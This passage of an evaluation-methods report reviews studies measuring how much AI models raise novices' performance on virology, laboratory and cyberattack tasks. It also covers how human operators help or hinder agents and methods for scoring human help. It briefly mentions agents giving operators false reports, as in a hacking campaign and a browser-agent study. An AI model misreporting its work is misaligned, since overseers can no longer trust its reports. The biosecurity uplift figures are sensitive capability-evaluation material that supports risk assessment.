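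On the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting experiments, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. Experts without AI scored 22.2% and 31.0% on these two tests, less than the novices with models. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead may come from having more time. Of the four benchmarks with expert scores, experts did better than the assisted novices only on a molecular biology test, by 32.5% to 25.3%.

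The largest uplift was on a coding task, where people with models scored 77.8% and people without them scored 16.7%. Fifteen people did that task, so these scores would fit 7 of 9 people succeeding with models and 1 of 6 without.

The models didn't help on the virology design exercise. The internet group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it.

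### The models without the novices

Zhang and colleagues also ran the models alone on the benchmarks, which makes it possible to calculate the team gain.

| Benchmark | Novices with models (HA) | Models alone (A) | Team gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | −23.9 points |
| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | −18.3 points |
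| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | +0.2 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on expert knowledge in many fields | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average model) | +6.7 or +17.1 points |

The models alone often beat the novices who were using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices weren't getting the best available help from the models, and suggest that the novices may have trusted them too little.

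The measured team gain depends on whether the team is compared with the best model or the average one. An operator who doesn't know which model is best might do no better than the average by picking one and copying its answers. On the human pathogen test, the best model must have scored at least as high as the average, so the team's gain over it was at most 0.2 points and probably negative.

For the written benchmarks, the researchers gave the models a plain prompt, while the novices had several models, the internet and at least 90 minutes per question. More elicitation would probably have raised the models' solo scores, so too much effort on the models probably doesn't explain why the novices did worse than the models alone on the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench.

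The positive result on Humanity's Last Exam is weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions, but the study used only 18 questions from this benchmark. The score of 27.8% is 5 out of 18, so the lead over the best model was about one question. A few participants also found questions from the benchmark posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

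Novices with models also beat the average model on the virology design exercise, but that comparison doesn't show much about ability. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and Zhang and colleagues scored each refusal as zero. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the human participants, so they graded people and models on slightly different criteria.

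### Novices in a laboratory

The written results may not carry over to a laboratory. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers who tested this wrote that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

The resulting trial is the 153-person one that CSIS cites. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. They had to work out the method themselves and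 choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers.

The five tasks used a harmless virus to represent the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Some of the single-task rates in the table below are derived from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

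| Task | Internet only (H) | With models (HA) | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 points |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 points |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 points |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 points |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 points |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The cell result was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% with models, 62.5% without), but the researchers didn't correct for making several comparisons.

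Models seem to have helped people get further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. People with models also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average. This resembles the "onboarding" uplift in RAND's security trial, where AI helped novices most at the start.

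Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do it with AI, though anything from 15% to 52% would be consistent with the data. They chose this analysis after the trial ended, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

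The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the completion rates it produced. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, they estimate they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

Outside forecasters were too optimistic as well. Experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) had expected rates of 12% and 27%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They therefore didn't expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory uplift.

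### A pilot at Los Alamos

In a smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Five used ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. Each had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein related to insulin.

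Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. One person in each group finished every step but had no detectable protein at the end, so three people with ChatGPT and two without it made the protein. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a lead at least as large as four to three half the time.

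Experts also helped participants who were stuck, for instance by working with them on another prompt, so both groups' results are less like those of a novice working alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the task didn't separate the groups well because most people without AI could do it, and that this may be partly due to the experts' help. By contrast, Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask anyone for help.

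The most useful finding may be about equipment. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. An expert would know the button didn't exist, but a novice might waste a lot of time looking for it. A written test wouldn't detect this kind of error unless its questions covered the particular machine being used. The problem seemed to go away with o1, although participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

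### Why laboratory uplift was smaller

The review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) considers the two larger studies together and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Participants in both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models are unlikely to explain the difference.

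But part of the gap comes from how the results are expressed. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, while the 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so the figure to compare with 1.42 is 3.4. In percentage points, the average uplift on the written tasks (12 points) was slightly smaller than the uplift on growing cells (13.6 points). The written ratio is so large partly because novices without AI got almost everything wrong.

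Even so, novices without AI also did badly at assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA, and models helped less with those tasks than with the written ones. Novices' lack of manual skill isn't enough by itself to explain why models helped less. Suppose a novice succeeds only if he has a good plan and carries it out well, and that the two are independent. If 10% have a good plan and half of those carry it out well, 5% succeed. If AI raises the share with a good plan to 34% without improving manual skill, 17% succeed, so the success rate rises 3.4-fold, as much as the share with a good plan.

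So a model must also have improved the plans less in the laboratory, or made them harder to carry out. One likely reason is that common laboratory methods are already well documented online. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The questions in the written tests were much harder to answer with a search engine, so the models could help more. Another reason is that the models were bad at some of the planning. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. As a result, people with models got the right materials at about the same rate as people without them, even though they submitted their first request sooner.

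A wrong answer may also matter more in a laboratory, where it can spoil several days of work, than on a written test, where it loses one mark. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices averaged only about 45% accuracy on answers that they had reached with a model and were completely confident in.

### When the model has no hands

For physical tasks, the team gain is easy to calculate but almost uninformative. A model without a robot completes 0% of the core laboratory tasks by itself, so in the trial by Hong and colleagues A is 0 and the team gain is 5.2 points. The uplift was −1.4 points, so the novices would have done about as well without the model. The whole team score counts as their contribution because only they could do the physical work. A positive team gain therefore doesn't show that a person corrected the model or contributed any knowledge. Uplift is the useful measure here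 because both groups can do the physical work and only one has the model.

Researchers can still measure some of the operator's contribution by separating the decisions from the manual work. In the DNA assembly task, a model given the same list as the participants could choose the materials alone. If it chose correctly 60% of the time and novices using it did so only 30% of the time, the novices would be losing accuracy in asking the question or using the answer. If both chose correctly 30% of the time, the model's own ability would be the limit.

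Because the model can't do the manual steps itself, an evaluator could have a trained technician follow its instructions exactly, without correcting them, and compare the result with a novice's. This would show how much of the failure comes from poor instructions, though it wouldn't be a true solo score, since a skilled technician makes many small adjustments without thinking.

Robots could eventually make such substitutes unnecessary. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a protocol and ran it on a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA. For a step like this, an evaluator can measure A directly. But this is only one step, and someone still has to set up and stock the robot. The result is more relevant to the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that covers a model connected to laboratory equipment than to a novice at a bench.

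### Trials with newer models

All three trials with novices used models from 2025 or earlier. Such results can go out of date quickly. In the security experiments, RAND's retest with agents reversed the findings of a trial that had ended only months before. An eight-week laboratory trial is also much more expensive to repeat than a written biology test given to new models alone.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test in which Reflection, Beam's developer, asked a small number of novices to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Some used an early version of Beam and others used Kimi K3, both 2026 models. Reflection graded the plans against 14 indicators. The Beam group produced fewer plans that scored above zero, and its best score was lower.

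Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available, and the comparison with Kimi K3 suits that question. It doesn't measure uplift, because no group worked without AI. It also doesn't measure team gain, because neither model wrote a plan alone. If novices with Kimi K3 already do much better than novices with only the internet, Beam could score lower than Kimi K3 and still provide a lot of uplift. Nobody carried out the plans, and Hong and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that a better plan leads to success in the laboratory.

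There seem to be no reported results yet from laboratory trials with 2026 models. In November 2026, Reflection was in the early stages of running laboratory trials for models more capable than Beam.

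## When a human holds an agent back

In the biology study, novices often scored lower than the models they were using, and in the student security competition the average team solved far fewer challenges than the best agent. A person can lower an agent's score by giving it a vague goal, leaving out something it needs to know, rejecting a correct result, keeping it waiting, or accepting a wrong result and so missing a chance to improve the score. Researchers have studied most of these failures outside security, and some of the most detailed measurements come from medicine.

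### Information lost in both directions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever method they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

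When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, a team gain of about −60 points. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time and people using them less than 44.2%, a team gain of about −12 points. The models also gave people no uplift. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, and chose the right course of action about as often.

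In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, 26 points lower than when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 the user gave only part of the necessary information at first, though in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's answer could be.

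At least another 34 points were lost after that, because users often left the relevant condition out of their final response. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

Some of the loss comes from how the researchers tested the models alone. They gave each model the whole scenario in writing, whereas a participant had to decide which parts to pass on. A security agent tested alone has the same advantage, because evaluators write clear instructions and a real operator may not. But an agent on a network can look up much of what its operator forgets to mention, while a chatbot can't examine a patient, so the loss from missing context is probably smaller with agents. The loss from operators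 ignoring good answers could be just as large if they have the final say.

Expert operators can also hold a model back. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored about 90%. The team gain was about −14 points compared with the model alone, even though physicians should be able to describe a case properly.

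### Wrong answers accepted, right answers spoiled

An operator who accepts a wrong result doesn't change the score, because the agent would have failed anyway. The team gain turns negative only when the operator spoils work that the agent would have got right. Both mistakes can happen in the same session, but an operator who accepts wrong results has to check more carefully, while one who spoils correct work might do better to leave the agent alone.

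*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people notice the mistakes of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company could edit the agent's plan, reject its actions and take over the browser. They still got wrong results in 1 of 9 attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at collecting recipes and 10 of 12 at working out the savings from an aquarium pass. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, though the browser showed two.

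In later studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Each study had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Operators in the GTG-1002 campaign would have been in a similar position when they received false reports, because they had a plausible account of the work and a few minutes to check it.

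*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a person and an agent share a task, includes cases of spoiled work. A language model played the person. Five older models had a success rate 8.4 points higher on average in an equal partnership with this simulated user than when working alone. Some gain was likely, because the simulated user often held information that the agent needed.

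They then gave the simulated user more initiative, so that it volunteered relevant information at a fixed point without being asked. Across 145 coding and research tasks, this led to success on 27 tasks that the equal partnership had failed and to failure on 13 that it had solved. On the 30 research tasks, the total solved rose only from 20 to 21 because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The extra initiative led to success on 8 of the 10 tasks that the equal partnership had failed, but to failure on 7 of the 20 it had solved.

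Wu and colleagues ran each task once per setting, so some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance. Simulated users are also a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients got better results than the people had, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated.

### Waiting for a person

An agent that stops to ask for approval can't do anything until someone answers. Eight of the 12 participants in the first browser study wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, largely because it was slow. An operator who does this will sometimes return to find the agent waiting for an answer. He also has to work out what it did while he was away, which participants found tedious because the logs were long and repetitive.

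Delays matter more as agents get faster. Suppose an agent needs ten approvals and waits three minutes for each. If its own work takes 100 minutes, the waiting adds 30%. If a newer agent does the same work in 10 minutes, the waiting makes the job take four times as long. Both human-agent teams would get the same score on a test without a time limit, but a 30-minute limit would make the second team fail a job that its agent could have finished alone in 10 minutes.

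### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone (H), the AI alone (A) and the two together (HA). Most of the systems were older kinds of AI that gave advice, and in more than 95% of cases a person made the final decision. The analysis is useful history, but it covers very little that resembles a modern agent.

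Vaccaro and colleagues call the team's advantage over people alone (HA − H) "human augmentation" and its advantage over the better of the two (HA − max(H, A)) "human-AI synergy". Because the experiments used different scales, they expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower.

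In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a much larger analysis of experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
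| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 | – |
| The same, where people alone were better | +0.46 | – |

The −0.23 compares the team with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, so it isn't the average team gain. When the AI was better, the comparison is with the AI alone, so the −0.54 does measure team gain. When people were better, the comparison is with the human alone, and the team's lead over the AI is larger than the 0.46 in the table. Operators therefore helped the AI a good deal when they were better than it at the task and held it back when they were worse.

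One of the experiments produced both results with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, a team gain of −4 points. People classifying images of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, a team gain of +17. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The AI raised people's scores by 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds, so a trial that measured only uplift would have ranked the two tasks the other way round.

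The type of task also mattered. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, and in those the team did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (+0.19) but not significantly different from zero. Writing a laboratory protocol or breaking into a network is more like creating something than choosing an option. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, too few to show whether that helps.

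The average loss may have changed even over those few years. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. A re-analysis of the same papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), found tentative evidence that results were better when participants were told whether their answers were right. An attacker often gets that feedback immediately, because an exploit works or it doesn't, while a novice growing cells may wait days for it.

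The 2026 analysis is better evidence about current kinds of AI, and it again found a loss. But the −0.35 comes from only the 54 of its 451 experiments that had measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though the researchers treat this finding as exploratory. They checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and they included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test older models.

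Both analyses are also slightly biased against teams, because they compare each team with either people alone or AI alone, whichever scored higher. Suppose people and AI are equally good, with a true score of 70%, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The higher of the two measured scores will be about 72.8% on average, so a team that also scores 70% will seem 2.8 points worse. The bias is small when one side is clearly better. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that people and AI can do together but neither can do alone, where an operator might matter most.

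### Operator skill

If weak operators hold agents back, better ones should get more out of them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the most evidence on this. It analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the person's expertise at that task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them.

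A session counted as a "verified success" if a model judged that the person had achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved code. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate or higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
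| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

In sessions that ran into trouble, meaning the transcript showed errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user, experts recovered almost four times as often as novices. Across all sessions, experts succeeded about twice as often. This fits the idea that operators contribute most when an agent fails. But the gap in percentage points is no larger after trouble than it is overall, because few troubled sessions ended in a verified success for anyone.

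Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as useful as mastery. A programming background mattered less. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%. An attacker who understood how companies defend their networks but couldn't program might therefore get more from an agent than a programmer who knew nothing about security. (Claude Code sessions are mostly ordinary work, so this is an extrapolation.)

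These data are observational, and a model rated both skill and success, so the two ratings could be linked for reasons other than skill. If Claude misunderstands a request and has to correct the user, the user looks less expert and the session is more likely to fail. Experienced people may also run tests and save their code more often, which makes success easier to verify but not more likely. These habits are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because it is about as large in percentage points on the looser measure (77% against 91–92%), which doesn't require firm evidence.

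Anthropic compared operators with each other, and its data contain no score for Claude working alone. Novices could have a team gain of −10 points and experts +5, or novices +20 and experts +35, and the gap would be 15 points either way. The returns to expertise show that the choice of operator affects HA, but not whether any operator did better than the agent would have alone.

### Does the gain disappear as agents improve?

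The earlier chain model of a 32-step attack assumed that the operator never spoils a correct step. If the operator spoils a correct step with probability s, each step succeeds with probability p(1 − s) + (1 − p)dr, where p is the agent's own success rate and dr is the share of failures that the operator notices and repairs. The operator helps only if (1 − p)dr is greater than ps. The table shows results for an operator who repairs half of the failures and spoils 2% of the correct steps.

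| Agent's success rate per step | Solo score | Team score | Team gain | Spoil rate at which the gain is zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.08% | 2% | +2 points | 12.5% |
| 90% | 3% | 11% | +7 points | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19% | 24% | +4 points | 2.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 45% | −28 points | 0.5% |

The operator behaves the same way in every row. He lowers the best agent's score by 28 points because it makes few mistakes that he can fix and takes many correct steps that he can spoil. He could avoid the loss by leaving the agent alone, but he would need to know how good it is.

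Teams of AI agents alone show a similar pattern. *TeamBench* (2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents in separate roles on 155 tasks. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks where the single agent had scored lowest, and 6.8 to 10.1 points lower on the three fifths where the single agent had scored highest. One proposed explanation is that the checking agent sometimes overwrote work that would have passed. But some of the pattern could be chance. If the paper used the same runs to sort the tasks and to compare scores, the lowest group would include tasks where the single agent had been unlucky, and any second attempt would tend to do better on those.

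Anthropic has tested both stages of this change on one set of tasks. In August 2025 it divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed 7 of 8 tasks and the team without it completed 6. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. People were adding a great deal, since Opus 4.1, the model at the time, got stuck on connecting to the robot and couldn't do the work alone.

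The assisted team also wasted some of Claude's help. The team wrote about nine times as much code as the other, some of it for side projects. One member had almost solved the problem of tracking the robot's position, with only the coordinates flipped, but the team switched to a different approach. When that failed, they went back and fixed the original. They also trained their detector to look for a green ball, which confused the robot when the ball was on green artificial grass.

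In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved its commands and each move to a new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. It wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

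Like RAND's retest, the comparison changes the model, the scaffold and the human role at once. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Nobody paired people with Opus 4.7, so it is unknown how much a team would gain with the new model. On those four tasks, though, an operator could have saved little time and could easily have slowed the work. Ilie and colleagues describe a sequence in which models first help people, people then help models, and finally models do most of the work.

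Chess is the best-known precedent for that sequence. In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov argued in a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books* that the amateurs' skill in directing their machines had mattered more than the grandmasters' knowledge of chess.

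Chess programs later became far stronger than any person. Top-level games in correspondence chess, where players may use these programs, now nearly always end in draws. Human help may now add almost nothing, but it is hard to tell, because good play by both sides probably leads to a draw and a small advantage would rarely change the result. Chess also favours the machine in ways that an attack on a network does not. The rules never change, and both players can see the whole board, so an operator has no missing information, such as a password, to supply.

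Some tasks in Project Fetch still needed people. Opus 4.7 could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People could do that with a handheld controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it. An expert could therefore have raised the score on that task from zero, but not the score on the five tasks that Opus 4.7 completed. Ilie and colleagues think that current models could very likely bring the ball back with more time and a better scaffold.

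The Claude Code data also give some reason to doubt that the value of a good operator is falling quickly. The gap in success between software workers and other people stayed about the same over the seven months, even as both groups improved. However, Anthropic did not measure expertise by occupation. It wrote that if expertise helped less in future, that would suggest models were starting to supply the judgement people now bring.

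Meanwhile, people were using the agent for harder work. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. This shift affects how evaluators interpret a falling team gain. On a fixed set of tasks, the gain can't exceed 100% minus the solo score, so when an agent's solo score rises from 40% to 95%, the largest possible gain falls from 60 points to 5. If evaluators then switch to harder tasks, the solo score drops and an operator has room to help again. The gain can therefore shrink on old tasks and still be large on tasks that agents have only just begun to fail.

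## Measuring human help during an agent's run

An operator can raise an agent's score only on tasks that it fails alone. An evaluator can therefore test the agent alone first, then bring in people for the tasks it failed and record how much help it needs to complete them. This requires fewer people than a full trial because the solo runs need no participants.

### Counting help in bits

Google DeepMind published an early method of this kind in 2024, though its purpose was to estimate how often an agent would succeed alone at very hard tasks. An agent might succeed at such a task once in thousands of attempts, which is too rare to measure by repeating the task. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests the method.

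In expert best-of-N, the model proposes N possible next actions at each step, ranked by the probability it gives them. An expert picks the first one they expect to make progress, and the agent carries it out. Picking the action at rank i counts as log2(i(i + 1)) bits of help.

The formula comes from giving rank i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first rank, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities add up to 1 over an infinite list, and an event with probability q carries −log2(q) bits of information. An expert who has to go further down the list therefore gives the agent more information.

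Suppose a task takes five steps and the expert picks ranks 1, 1, 3, 1 and 10. The help totals 1 + 1 + 3.6 + 1 + 6.8 = 13.4 bits. DeepMind's method converts this to a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/110, or 1 in 10,560, which is its estimate of how often the agent would finish the task alone.

Højmark and colleagues checked such estimates of an agent's unaided success rate on ten short tasks, such as debugging a script, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They ran each task 100 times without help to find the real success rate, then three times with an expert choosing among 16 proposals per step. The estimates were too low on all ten tasks and were only weakly related to the real rates. In the simplest task, the agent had to submit the number 1, then keep doubling it and submitting the result, for eight rounds in all. It succeeded alone 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%.

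The error arises because approving the model's first choice counts as one bit even when the expert has nothing to correct, so eight such approvals give an estimated success rate of 1/2^8, or 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues argue that no other way of converting bits into a success rate would work in general. An evaluator could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a line of text, until its bit count matched that of a hard task, but the two tasks would still have very different success rates.

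This rules out the bit count as an estimate of A, the solo score, but each guided run is also a run by a team. In the example above, the expert accepted the model's first choice at three steps and overruled it at two. Those counts describe what the operator did without any conversion into a probability. If a newer model finished the same task and was overruled only once, the team would depend less on its expert. A team score would also have to include runs that failed despite the expert's help, which Højmark and colleagues left out of their averages because a probability of zero corresponds to an infinite number of bits.

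The method covers only the help an expert gives by choosing among the model's proposals. He can't supply a missing file or do a step by hand. The method also takes a lot of work for a short task, since the expert has to read 16 proposals to get through the five steps in the example.

### Starting the agent partway through

DeepMind's other method splits a task into milestones, stages that the agent has to complete in order. Evaluators test each stage separately, starting the agent as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. If an agent has a 1 in 20 chance at each of two stages, it completes both 1 time in 400. A hundred full runs would produce no successes about 78% of the time, whereas a hundred attempts at each stage would almost certainly produce some successes at both.

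Højmark and colleagues found that the method worked well when they counted a run as successful only if the agent reached every milestone in order. When they graded only the final answer, as an attacker would, the method underestimated the success rate because agents had found other routes to the answer. For seven of the ten tasks, the real success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval. On a scavenger hunt through a set of folders, the estimate was 39% and the real rate was 79%.

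Milestones are more useful for estimating what an operator could add, since starting the agent at the third stage is equivalent to having an operator do the first two. Suppose an agent has success rates of 90%, 80%, 5% and 90% on four stages. It completes the whole task about 3% of the time alone and about 65% of the time if an operator does the third stage. If the agent can sometimes get around the third stage, the bias also makes this calculation overstate what the operator adds, because the agent's real solo score is higher than 3%.

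*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) uses a similar design for defensive work. On 615 tasks, an agent has to find a flaw in a piece of software, prove it with an input that crashes the program, and then write a patch. In a separate setting, the evaluators give the agent the crashing input and the crash log, and it only has to write the patch. Comparing the two settings shows roughly how much an operator who had already found the flaw would add. The estimate is rough because an agent that finds the flaw itself has less of its $10 and 90 minutes left for the patch.

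### Rescuing failed tasks

A simpler method is to rerun only the tasks that the agent failed, this time with an operator. If A is the solo score and r is the rescue rate, the estimated team score is

A + (1 − A)r

The agent that Tang and colleagues tested solved 12 of 17 challenges alone, and human help rescued 2 of the other 5, so the formula gives a team score of 14 of 17. But five challenges are too few to estimate the rescue rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%, so even if we take the solo score as known, the team score on a large set of similar challenges could be anywhere from 72% to 96%.

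An evaluator needs many failed tasks to narrow the interval. If human help would rescue 40% of the tasks an agent fails, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 92 failures. An agent that solves 71% of tasks would have to attempt more than 300 to fail that many.

The formula also leaves out tasks that the agent solved alone but would have failed with the operator's help. To check for this, an evaluator could mix some solved tasks in with the failed ones without telling the operators which are which. This would also be more realistic, because a real operator doesn't know at the start that the agent will fail.

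A rerun is also another attempt, and an agent that fails a task once will sometimes succeed the next time with no help. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It fails about 50, and if it retries those with an operator who does nothing, it solves about 25 of them. The rescue rate is about 50% and the formula gives a team score of about 75%, even though the operator added nothing.

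To measure how much operators add, the evaluator can randomly assign each failed task to a rerun with an operator or to a control group, where the agent tries again alone with the same budget. If the agent solves 10 of 20 tasks with an operator and 5 of another 20 alone, the operators account for 25 percentage points of the 50% success rate. With groups this small, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −4 to +54 percentage points. Solo reruns use only computing time, so the evaluator can run the agent ten more times on every failed task and save the operators' time for the rest of the experiment.

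*AgentCyberRange* (2026) compares help with retries on the same tasks, although the help consists of prepared hints. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved an average of 16% of web security tasks per attempt without hints, and its best result out of three attempts was 28%. When the evaluators told it which pages were vulnerable, it averaged 32% per attempt, and its best result was 47%. One attempt with the hint therefore did slightly better on average than the best of three without it. If the agent had had the same 16% chance on every task, three attempts would have solved 41% at least once. The lower figure of 28% suggests that it kept failing the same tasks, which are the ones where an operator can help.

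### Success against human time

A rescue rate is the same whether the operator types one sentence or does most of the task. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to log each intervention and the time it took.

*ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of 436 tasks in professional software such as Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD, tested agents with and without human help on a set of tasks in the code editor VSCode. Each agent worked alone, then with an expert who watched and could take over at any point, and then with an expert who helped only when asked.

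| Tasks and model | Agent alone | Expert may take over | Expert helps on request | Takeovers per task | Time the expert spent operating, per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
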